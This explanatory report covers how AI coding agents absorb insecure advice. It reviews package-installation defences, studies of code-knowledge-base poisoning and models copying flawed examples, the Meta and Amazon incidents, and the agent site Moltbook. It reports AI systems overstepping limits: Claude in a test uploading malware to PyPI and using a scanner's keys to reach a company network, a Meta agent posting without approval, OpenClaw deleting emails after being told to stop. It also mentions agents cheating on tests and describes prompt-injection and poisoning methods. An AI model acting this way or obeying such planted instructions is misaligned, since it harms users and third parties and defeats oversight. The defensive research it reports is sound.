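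A waiting period can also fail without anyone noticing. Nesbitt describes how a contributor to Nx, a set of tools for programmers, installed a malicious package in May 2026 that was 77 minutes old. The project had set a seven-day wait, but its version of the installer predated that setting and ignored it. Passwords and keys stolen through the package helped attackers release a malicious Nx product a week later. A company can test for this problem by trying to install a harmless package published that day and checking that the installer blocks it. It also needs a way to make exceptions, because a strict wait also delays urgent security fixes.

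### Approved lists and publisher checks

An approved list is the strictest of the four defences. The installer accepts only packages that someone at the company has reviewed, so an agent that reads a malicious answer can't install the package it names without asking. Restricting which websites an agent may visit doesn't replace the list, because an agent that can reach PyPI can reach every package on it.

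The list should name exact versions. A reviewer who checked spl-types on 25 June would have found a harmless package, but approving the name alone would have let in the malware on 3 July. Even an approved version can fetch other code later. Nesbitt cites a December 2023 attack on Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets. Applications that used its software loaded the latest version of one component every time they ran, so the malicious version reached them without a new installation.

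The main drawback of having a reviewer approve packages is the time it takes. An agent may request several packages in an afternoon, and a busy reviewer may approve them after a glance at the page the agent cites. That page would have been a detailed answer on a popular thread for the Raydium package, and the company's own website for a package in an llms.txt file.

Checking a package's publisher and age takes less time, and an agent can do much of it. For pytoileur, the new account and two-word description would have been enough to raise suspicion. The Raydium package had a more convincing name, but a search of Raydium's website would have found no official Python library. The lack of an official library doesn't prove that a package is malicious, because volunteers publish many useful packages for other companies' services, but it is a good reason to find out who published the package.

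A company's llms.txt file can name a package the company doesn't own, so an agent can't verify the package by checking that the documentation names it. The agent needs to look up the package's publisher on the registry and find out whether that account belongs to the company. The packages in the Pandex experiment would have failed this check, since the researchers had registered them.

A publisher's PyPI record can also be misleadingly clean. Gelb and Zornstein found that PyPI removes all traces of a malicious package but often leaves the publisher's username in place. Anyone who later looks up that user sees an account with no packages and no sign of what it published before.

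### Isolated test environments

In an isolated test environment, often a container or a virtual machine, an agent can try a package without access to the rest of the computer. If the environment contains no passwords or wallets, malware has little to steal. This would have protected the Raydium victims who kept their wallets on the computer where they programmed. It works whether the package's name came from a forum, official documentation or the model's training.

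Pip prepares packages in a build environment that is called "isolated" but doesn't give this protection. As Nesbitt notes, the environment only keeps Python packages apart from each other. The build program can still read the user's files.

Limiting an agent's network access helps less than keeping passwords out of its environment. In an earlier attack on Nx, in August 2025, malware stole passwords and keys during installation and uploaded them to public pages on GitHub. Many coding agents need GitHub for their work, so a company that limited network access would probably still have allowed that connection.

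Companies also use test environments to find out whether a package is malicious, but this is less reliable. The program that pytoileur downloaded had features that made such analysis harder. OSV's *MAL-2026-5338* (2026) records a package from June 2026 that stole passwords and wallets and could detect test environments. Such a package could do nothing harmful during the test and start stealing once the company used it in a real program. A test that finds nothing therefore doesn't replace checking the publisher.

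The test environment must also protect outsiders from what is in it. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a test in which Claude found instructions to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI. Claude wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to the real PyPI, which it could reach from the test environment. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 computers outside the test downloaded it. One was a security company's scanner, which installed new packages to analyse them. Claude's code used passwords or keys on the scanner to get into other parts of the company's network. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, Anthropic promised tighter controls afterwards but did not commit to keeping models off the internet during tests.

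## What coding models do with insecure examples

An agent that reads an insecure answer does no harm if its model recognises the flaw and writes something safer. To test whether models do this, researchers have given them flawed examples and checked the code they write. Most of these tests used models that are now old. In the most recent test, from November 2026, insecure examples still made code by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra less secure.

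### How retrieval picks an example

Some coding tools search a collection of existing code before the model writes anything, and add the best matches to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented code generation, and the search program is the retriever. A common kind of retriever uses an embedding model, which turns the request and every piece of code in the collection into lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever compares two lists like this:

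similarity = (sum of the products of the numbers in each position) ÷ (length of the first list × length of the second)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If the list for a request is (3, 4) and the list for a piece of code is (4, 3), their similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A second piece of code with the list (5, 0) scores 15 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.6, so the retriever ranks the first piece higher. Real lists have about a thousand numbers.

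This calculation doesn't take security into account. The invoice program's `verify=False` line and the safe version do the same job and look almost alike, so they would probably get similar scores.

### Adding flawed code to the collection

*Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker adds flawed code to such a collection. The researchers started with 12,053 C, C++, Java and Python functions from real projects. Programmers had fixed a security flaw in each function, so the researchers had both a flawed and a fixed version. At first the collection held only the fixed versions.

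The researchers then asked four models to write each function from a description. For each request, they added between one and nine flawed functions that resembled the description, and the retriever gave the model one example. They tried a retriever that compares meanings, as above, and an older kind that looks for shared words. The table shows the percentage of the models' code that was vulnerable.

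| Model | By meaning: no flawed code added | One added | Nine added | By shared words: no flawed code added | One added | Nine added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| CodeLlama (13B) | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

Another AI model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged whether the code was vulnerable, using notes on how each flaw arises and how programmers fix it. Two of the researchers checked 360 of its verdicts by hand and found that 72% to 84% were right, depending on the programming language, so the percentages of vulnerable code are rough. But the same model assessed the code before and after the attack, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain increases of 16 to 19 points.

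The first flawed function caused most of the damage. After the researchers added it, the meaning-based retriever gave GPT-4o a flawed example for 38% of requests. If GPT-4o's code for the other requests didn't change, about two-thirds of the code it wrote after seeing a flawed example must have been vulnerable.

The word-based retriever picked the flawed function for only 5% of requests, because it was worse at finding relevant code of any kind. Those retrievals could have raised the share of vulnerable code by at most about 4 points, so the 6-point increases for Llama 3 and CodeLlama must be partly noise.

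The experiment also gave the models unusually good examples before the attack, because the meaning-based retriever's first choice was usually the fixed version of the function the model had to write. The results therefore compare a model that has seen a correct answer with one that has often seen a flawed one, so the effect could be smaller where the original collection is less helpful.

An attacker who can't predict the requests has a much harder task. When the researchers spread flawed code across common kinds of functions instead, they needed 9,642 flawed functions to reach 35% of requests, slightly below the share a single targeted function had reached. Forums make requests easy to predict because people post the exact error messages that others will later search for.

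Some flaws spread more easily than others. When the retrieved example had a cross-site request forgery flaw, the kind that Spring Security's tokens prevent, the judge found 79% of the models' code vulnerable. For flaws that let users upload dangerous files, the figure was 36%.

### Flawed examples written for one task

Lin and colleagues' attacker could only choose from existing flawed code. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) created new flawed examples. They added a specific flaw and a false comment about safety to each of 85 secure Java and C functions, without changing the job it did. One function puts a user's name into a web page without removing any code hidden in the name, under the comment "All output is properly escaped to prevent injection vulnerabilities".

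They added these functions to a collection of 12,053 fixed ones and asked three models to write code for the same 85 tasks. The retriever ranked the planted function among its top three results every time.

| Model | Reproduced the flaw | Reproduced it despite security guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama (13B) | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |
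| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |

When the researchers replaced the planted functions with secure ones, Code Llama's code still had the flaw in 25 of the 85 cases, so the attack roughly tripled how often the flaw appeared. The security guidance, which came from the system in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, helped all three models, but none reliably.

The attack didn't depend on exact wording. After the researchers rephrased every request, Code Llama reproduced the flaw in 78 cases instead of 79. In 50 tasks that the attack hadn't targeted, the retriever picked a planted function for eight, and six of those ended in flawed code.

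These results are weak evidence about the models that most agents use now. All three models tested are small enough to run on a laptop, and the researchers turned off their built-in reasoning. The results also depend on which AI judge checked the answers, since the main judge found the flaw in 68 of Qwen's 85 answers and a second judge found it in all 85.

### Insecure code already in the project

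Bad advice can influence an agent long after someone first followed it. If `verify=False` stays in the invoice program, an agent that later writes a similar download may read that line and copy it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of copying with five recent models, running in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The agents could explore each project and decide what to read.

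In the first experiment, the researchers removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project and asked the agent to write it again from a description. They chose places where programmers had once made a memory error, such as not checking whether data would fit in the space set aside for it. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary check and one where it didn't. The researchers then built the program and gave it an input known to crash the flawed version.

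All five models wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The drop ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

This is stronger evidence than an AI judge's verdict, because the researchers ran a real attack against each program. But they used only 20 tasks from five projects, and they picked places where the agent had something similar to copy. They also counted code as working if the program built, without testing everything it was supposed to do.

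In the second experiment, three of the models had to write a web application in a folder that already contained up to five finished ones, which the new application didn't need. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing applications reduced the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. Existing applications had little effect if their flaws couldn't occur in the new one. An insecure example therefore seems to do most harm when it closely matches the task, as useful forum answers do.

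### An experiment that found little effect

*SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding that includes new experiments, had more encouraging results. It tested six models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by showing them 200 short functions from real projects, in either a flawed or a fixed version, and asking them to write code. The models reproduced flaws only 1 to 5.5% more often after seeing the flawed version, and the difference was not statistically significant. The result was similar whether the models were told to imitate the function closely or only to write a related one.

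Other numbers in *SoK* are more compatible with insecure examples having an effect. On average, each model produced about 48 flaws that appeared only after it had seen the flawed version, and about 31 that appeared only after it had seen the fixed one. The first number is about 50% larger than the second, although the paper treats them as balancing out.

The method for finding flaws may also have hidden a difference. The researchers apparently had an AI model look for flaws, and about 45% of the code counted as vulnerable even without a bad example. In a separate test in the paper, all six models were mediocre at telling flawed code from sound code. Sun and colleagues' results are more convincing for current agents because they come from newer models and working attacks. Still, *SoK* is a good reason not to assume that every model copies every bad example.

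### Do models warn about flaws nobody mentioned?

Sometimes the insecure code is in the user's own question. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that resembles the invoice program. A Stack Overflow user had written a script that opened a list of web addresses and saved them to a file, and wanted to know why `%0A` appeared at the end of each one. The script contained `verify=False`. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all explained how to remove the extra characters, but none mentioned the certificate check.

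The researchers collected 300 such questions about Python and JavaScript. Each included code with a flaw that CodeQL had detected, but the person asking hadn't mentioned security. Another user had pointed out a security problem in half the threads. The researchers rewrote the code in the other half, for example by renaming variables, so that the models were less likely to recognise it from training. They gave all 300 questions to three models and read the 900 answers to see which contained a warning about the flaw.

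| Model | Another user had warned about security | Nobody had warned, and the code was rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 17% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 28% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 12% |

The researchers suggest that the models did better on the first group because they had seen those discussions in training. That may be part of the reason, but flaws that Stack Overflow users notice are probably also easier to spot.

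The models' warnings usually explained more fully than Stack Overflow users' warnings what caused the flaw, how someone could exploit it and how to fix it. Adding a short request such as "Address security vulnerabilities" made warnings somewhat more common in a small follow-up test, and giving the model CodeQL's findings also helped.

Asking for security made a large difference in an older comparison of ChatGPT with Stack Overflow. Firouzi and Ghafari took 100 Stack Overflow threads about encryption, each with an accepted answer and at least one broken security rule, and gave the questions to GPT-3.5. Only three of its answers followed all the rules, because it copied nearly every flaw in the questions. When the researchers asked for a secure solution, 42 answers followed all the rules. The researchers then pointed to each faulty line that was left and asked whether it was secure, which fixed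 another 26 answers. Most of the remaining 32 broke the researchers' rule against the CBC encryption mode.

Stack Overflow would not have helped a careless reader more than a plain request to ChatGPT. In the larger sample, 209 threads broke a rule and had an accepted answer, but only 17 of those answers (8%) fixed the problem or warned about it. A model can therefore improve on the forum when someone asks it for secure code, but it may otherwise repeat the forum's mistakes.

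Newer agents still seem to need prompting before they report flaws in their own code. After the experiment with C and C++ projects, Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review the flawed code they had just written and say whether it contained any bugs. GPT-6 Astra identified the exact flaw in 76% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 64%. But when the agents first handed over this code, Claude Opus 5.5 had warned the user about the flaw only 12% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 had never done so.

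In a separate conversation, the researchers asked why the agents had written the code that way. About three-quarters of the replies cited similar code elsewhere in the project. (A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but this one fits the experiment's results.)

An agent could therefore catch many of its own mistakes by reviewing its code as a separate step, though it would still miss roughly a quarter to a third of these flaws. The researchers tested this only on code they knew was flawed, so the results don't show how often the agents would report problems in sound code.

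### Code that works but isn't secure

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured how often coding agents write code that works but isn't secure. They used SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from real Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that a programmer had added with a security flaw, which was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and ran separate tests for whether the new version worked and whether it had the old flaw.

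Claude Sonnet 4, running in SWE-agent, wrote a working feature for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. About four-fifths of its working features were therefore insecure.

One task involved the password check in Django, a popular tool for building websites. The secure version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned an answer immediately in that case. It still checked passwords correctly, but an attacker could measure the response times and work out which usernames existed.

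Warning the agent about flaws in advance helped only a little. When the researchers told it which type of flaw to avoid, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose to 15.1%. When they asked it to identify the likely flaws itself, the share rose to 14.5%, but fewer of the features it built worked.

These tasks are harder than ordinary programming because the researchers chose features that people had already got wrong. The results therefore don't mean that four-fifths of all working AI-written code is insecure.

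Endor Labs, a software security company, runs a public leaderboard that ranks commercial agents on SusVibes. The table combines results from that leaderboard, Endor Labs' article on GPT-5.6 Sol, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026), and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). The last column is the second number divided by the first.

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that is secure |
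|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 23.5% | 33% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was much better than Claude Sonnet 4 at writing working code, but the share of code that was secure barely changed. As a result, Opus 4.6 produced code that looked finished but had a security flaw in 68% of tasks, compared with 39% for Sonnet 4. Claude Fable 5.1, tested in September 2026, did so in 50%.

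Small differences in the table may not be real. Endor Labs puts the uncertainty at 2 to 3 points, and Compagna gives lower scores of 67.6% and 20.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Endor Labs also changed its scoring after finding that some agents had cheated on the tests and that its old method had misjudged some solutions. Fixes for the security flaws are public, so a model might also remember one from training. The gap between working and secure code remained after the company corrected its results.

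Haynes estimates that Claude Fable 5.1 produced each secure solution for about $10, but that checking all of its solutions by hand would cost about $7,800. The insecure solutions also work, so someone has to read them too.

### Claims of safety and other cues

A model might give less weight to an example if it had evidence that the source was unreliable. None of the experiments on flawed examples described above gave the model an answer's score, its author's reputation or the kind of site it came from, so they can't show whether an agent would rely more on an answer with 200 upvotes than on one with none.

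Gadey and colleagues tested one cue, false comments about safety. Code Llama reproduced the flaw in 79 of 85 cases with the comments and in 77 without them. The comments had little room to increase copying because the model already reproduced nearly every flaw. They might have a larger effect on a model that usually avoids copying insecure code.

Misleading cues were more effective when models were looking for flaws. *SoK* found that renaming parts of the code or adding fake sanitisation, which appears to make data safe but doesn't, made all six models less accurate. The same changes could fool an agent that reviews a forum snippet.

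A comment can also contain an instruction. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) describes a prompt injection attack in which an attacker puts a request for insecure code in a comment in a forum snippet and waits for a programmer to paste the snippet into an AI coding tool. Gadey and colleagues' comments only described the code.

User instructions changed how much agents copied existing code, but didn't make them good at choosing what to copy. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow a project's existing style, insecure examples did more harm and, in the web application tests, secure examples did more good. Telling agents to be careful with existing code weakened both effects, apparently because they relied less on all of it instead of rejecting only the insecure parts. A general reminder about security worked better in the web application tests, where it improved the code even when there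 were no examples to copy. In the C and C++ tests, GPT-5.6 Sol with this reminder wrote secure code every time when the examples were secure, but only 68% of the time when they weren't.

### Will better models reject bad advice unaided?

There are good reasons to expect improvement. In the Endor Labs ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 alone wrote secure solutions for 37.4% of tasks, compared with 33.0% for 13 earlier combinations of agent and model put together. Agents can already name most of the flaws they copy, so they may need little new knowledge about security. They need to apply this knowledge while they write code, and AI companies could train them on projects that contain insecure code, as Sun and colleagues recommend. Companies have made progress on prompt injection, a similar problem, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

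But that progress may not help with the `verify=False` answer, which isn't prompt injection. The Endor Labs ranking is similarly limited because it measures how securely agents write code in general, not how they respond to bad advice. Sun and colleagues' experiment provides the most direct evidence on recent models. All five models tested copied insecure code, including the two newest.

Finding a flaw is also easier than fixing it properly. *SecProbe* (2026) tested agents on finding and fixing vulnerabilities in 353 tasks. The best agent, GLM 5.3, fully solved 28%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26%. Many of the other attempts partly succeeded, so an agent that notices bad advice may still replace it with an incomplete fix.

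Even a model that never copied a flaw it recognised would have trouble with advice whose danger isn't visible in the text. If researchers broke an encryption method after the model's training ended, an outdated answer recommending it would still look sound. The planted certificate file in the invoice example is even harder to detect, because the code that uses it is identical to the safe fix.

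## Two incidents at Meta and Amazon

Bad advice can also come from inside a company. In March 2026, journalists reported that employees at Meta and Amazon had followed inaccurate advice from AI tools at work. The Meta incident exposed sensitive data to staff without permission to see it, and the Amazon incident was an outage.

### The forum reply at Meta

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the Meta incident, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent was supposed to show the answer only to the engineer.

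An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could access company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

The press accounts differ on some details. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that the person who followed the advice was the one who had asked the question, while The Verge mentions only "an employee". ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the exposure lasted over two hours.

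Meta confirmed the incident, and its spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". This statement doesn't rule out that someone looked at the data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made data public.

The Decoder also reports that the agent's post was labeled as AI-generated. Clayton likewise mentions a disclaimer in the footer and says the employee's reply in the thread showed they knew they were dealing with a bot. Clayton seems to mean the employee who followed the advice.

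Clayton stressed that the agent had only posted an answer, and that the engineer could have prevented the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks". Privacy Guides relays an employee's comment that other security issues made the incident more severe, so the advice may not have been the only cause. Still, limiting the agent's access to data would not have prevented the mistake, because the agent "just needed a human to trust its output", as Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro.

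### The outdated wiki at Amazon

The Amazon incident came to light during a dispute about several outages. In the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. The newspaper had seen two versions of an internal document for a meeting about the outages. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and the second left this out.

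Amazon published a correction saying that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The table compares Amazon's position with the Financial Times reporting, as relayed in Fortune by Roytburg and by Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

| Subject | Financial Times, as relayed by Fortune | Amazon |
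|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | AI-assisted changes contributed to a "trend of incidents" | One incident involved an AI tool |
| AI coding | Some outages resulted from the use of AI coding features | No incident involved AI-written code |
| Approval | Senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff | No such requirement |

Amazon says the Financial Times has since corrected some of its claims, but Amazon's explanation is not entirely clear either. The same post calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames a user error whose impact Amazon's systems did not limit enough. Both explanations can be true if the AI tool's advice led to the error and weak safeguards let it spread.

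The headline of Roytburg's article goes further than the evidence by connecting the wiki advice with the website's crashes in general. In the largest outage, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account information for about six hours. Rogelberg reports that Amazon blamed that outage on "a software code deployment", and Amazon has not said that the wiki was involved.

There is also no public sign that the wiki incident exposed data or let in an attacker. Outdated advice caused an outage in that incident, whereas the Meta reply was insecure advice.

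### What a label, a link and a date would have told them

Citation can give a reader several kinds of information about advice, and the two incidents show how much their usefulness varies.

| Information shown | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Software wrote the reply, which the employee apparently knew | Probably nothing new, if the engineer was using the tool directly |
| Link to the source | The document behind the reply, if there was one | The wiki page behind the advice |
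| Last-reviewed date | Probably nothing useful, because the reply was new | How long ago someone had checked the page |

The label on the reply at Meta didn't prevent the mistake. One incident doesn't prove that labels never work, since other employees may have ignored the reply because of the label. But a label that appears on every answer from an agent can't help anyone tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

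With a link to the wiki page, the Amazon engineer could have checked the tool's advice against it. This would have helped if the tool had misread the page, but if the page itself contained the bad advice, the link would have made that advice look better supported. At Meta, the agent could have provided a link only if it had consulted a document instead of relying on its training.

The date would probably have been the most useful for the Amazon engineer. Suppose a wiki page explains how to move customers' requests from one group of servers to another, and the company later replaces the second group. The instructions still read well, but a note that nobody has reviewed them for three years gives the engineer a reason to ask a colleague. The note has to show the date of the last review, because even a spelling correction changes the date of the last edit. An old page can still be right, so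 the engineer would need to check the advice before rejecting it.

An AI tool could also use the date to put a warning in its answer, or to decline to give instructions from a page that nobody has reviewed since the system last changed. This would help even an engineer who never opens the page.

### How often people open the sources

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what an AI model tells them, 51% said they sometimes do, and 11% said they never do. In studies that record behaviour, people check much less often, at least when it comes to the links in the answer.

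The largest of these is the Pew Research Center's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the ordinary results. Only about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview led to a click on one of its cited sources. The researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the pages in April, by which time some Overviews may have changed. Most people also have little reason to check the answer to an everyday search.

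People open more sources when asked to judge an answer, but they still open few. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, but they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Even so, they typically rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5.

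*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 303 people put their own questions to ChatGPT and rated how much they trusted the answers. Participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, but on average those 83 did so for only two or three of their ten answers.

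Citations can make bad advice more convincing even when nobody checks them. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even when the researchers had replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions. Relevant links raised trust further, but five links raised it no more than one. People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, perhaps because people who doubt an answer are more likely to check its citations.

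Even users of AI research tools may not check carefully. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found clicks on at least 15% of the reports from a tool that finds papers. For a tool that writes longer reports, the average click-through rate was 5.5% for reports an AI model had judged good and 3.8% for those it had judged poor, so users clicked slightly less often in the reports that most needed checking.

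None of these people were about to change a live system. An engineer who is could do more harm by following bad advice, and so may check links more often, or may test the advice without opening its source. But if engineers opened links as rarely as Ouyang and Narechania's students did with ChatGPT, a link would stop only about 12 in 100 of them, even if opening it always revealed the mistake.

### Links that don't support the advice

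Someone who does open the link may find that the page doesn't support the advice. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested how often AI systems draw conclusions stronger than the evidence in their sources. They took the main conclusions from each system's reports. One AI agent searched the cited documents for evidence for each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. An AI judge then compared the conclusion with the evidence and scored the overstatement from 1 (none) to 5.

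A score of 3 or more meant the overstatement was serious enough to mislead. Depending on the question set, 25–27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 45–54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% from Gemini Deep Research. GPT-5.6 Luna, which did about as well as Sol, opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

These were long research reports, so the percentages don't apply directly to a short answer about a server. But Amazon's word "inferred" suggests something similar could have happened there. A wiki page might describe a procedure for one service, and the AI tool might recommend it for another. The link would be genuine, but the engineer would have to read the page closely to notice that it described a different service.

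How often a model cites sources is not a good guide to its accuracy either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models told to cite their sources. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Citation rate and accuracy were not significantly related across the six models, though six is too few to rule out a relationship.

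### Where a second approval would have helped

At Meta, someone could have stepped in before the agent posted its reply or before the employee made the change. If the agent had needed the engineer's approval to post, the engineer would have read the reply before it appeared on the forum, but an engineer who didn't know the answer might have approved it anyway.

A second approval before the change would probably have been more useful, if the reviewer had looked at the change itself and known who was supposed to have access to the data. The reviewer could also have asked for a security check, in which someone signs in with an account that shouldn't have access and tries to open the data. A functional check might not have been enough, because the change may have solved the problem in the original question.

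Telling an agent to ask for approval doesn't guarantee that it will. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to confirm before acting. According to Privacy Guides, it started deleting emails without permission and continued after she told it to stop. To make approval reliable, a company has to block the action until a person approves it.

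At Amazon, a second engineer might have recognised the advice as outdated if they knew the system, but might have approved it if they consulted the same wiki. Amazon denies introducing the approval rule described by the Financial Times, but it did require peer review for access to live systems after a separate outage in December 2025, which affected a tool for tracking cloud computing costs. Amazon blamed that outage on misconfigured permissions, while The Decoder reports that code changes by an agent contributed to it.

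Second approvals become less reliable when people have to give too many. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer considers human review a broken model because people are inconsistent, especially when the work is repetitive. Someone who approves fifty harmless changes a day may not look closely at the next one, so it makes sense to reserve second approvals for changes that could do serious damage, such as those that affect many customers or access to sensitive data. Roytburg relays a CNBC report that Amazon planned something similar, adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of its store.

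Amazon's complaint that the error spread too far suggests another safeguard. If engineers apply a change to a few servers first and watch what happens, they can limit the damage even when everyone involved believed the advice.

### What the public record leaves out

Neither Meta's statements nor the press accounts include the original question, the agent's reply or the change the employee made. Outsiders can't tell whether the agent relied on an old document, misread a good one or made the advice up, so they can't tell whether a link would have helped. It's also unclear how many employees could see the data, whether any did, and whether anyone else had to approve the change.

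Amazon's post doesn't give the date, length or severity of the wiki incident, or name the tool. Roytburg quotes the post as blaming "an agent", but Amazon's page has "an AI tool", so it isn't certain that the tool could act by itself. Most importantly for citation, Amazon doesn't say whether the tool showed the engineer a link to the wiki page or the page's date. If it did, the engineer either didn't check them or wasn't put off by what they showed.

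Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but it has not said whether it corrected or removed the wiki page. Even if it did, the old advice could remain in other documents and in agents' saved notes, just as old Stack Overflow code stayed in projects after someone fixed the original post.

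## Moltbook, a discussion site for agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026. Its agents check in on a timer and read whatever other people's agents have posted, whereas the AI tools at Meta and Amazon gave employees advice about a specific problem. Researchers found thousands of malicious posts from the site's first weeks, some with instructions for agents to run commands, install skills or send their traffic through a stranger's server. Nobody has measured how many agents followed these instructions.

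### How agents use the site

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built Moltbook with the help of his own agent. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million agents five days after he began work. As on Reddit, agents post on topic boards (called submolts), comment on each other's posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. They also collect karma, a score similar to reputation on Stack Overflow.

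Agents usually join through OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. OpenClaw runs continuously on its owner's computer and has a "heartbeat", a list of jobs that it carries out at regular intervals. The Moltbook skill includes an instruction to add the site to this list. At each check-in, the agent downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, for example by reading new posts and writing a comment. In the version of the skill that Willison read in January, check-ins were at least four hours apart. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared archived copies of the files and found that Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February.

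Agents repeatedly download Moltbook's instructions, so whoever controls its server can change what the agents do. Willison worried about what would happen if the site's owner turned dishonest or someone broke into the server. ClawHub, a registry of skills for OpenClaw, flags a copy of the Moltbook skill as suspicious for the same reason. Agents do seem to respond to changes in the instructions. Around 1 March, Moltbook added an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%, though Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change.

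According to Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, an agent that checks in requests the 15 newest posts from its own feed, the 15 newest from the whole site and the top ten "hot" posts. Cryptocurrency spam filled the lists of new posts, and some hot posts had stayed at the top for more than 17 days. An agent therefore read new posts that nobody had yet assessed and old ones it had probably seen before.

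### Comments, votes and karma

Several hot posts had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments, but they may not have had tens of thousands of readers, because the same agents came across the same posts at every check-in and could comment each time. They couldn't add upvotes this way, since upvoting a post a second time cancels the first vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and also found that upvotes did not grow in proportion to the size of a discussion.

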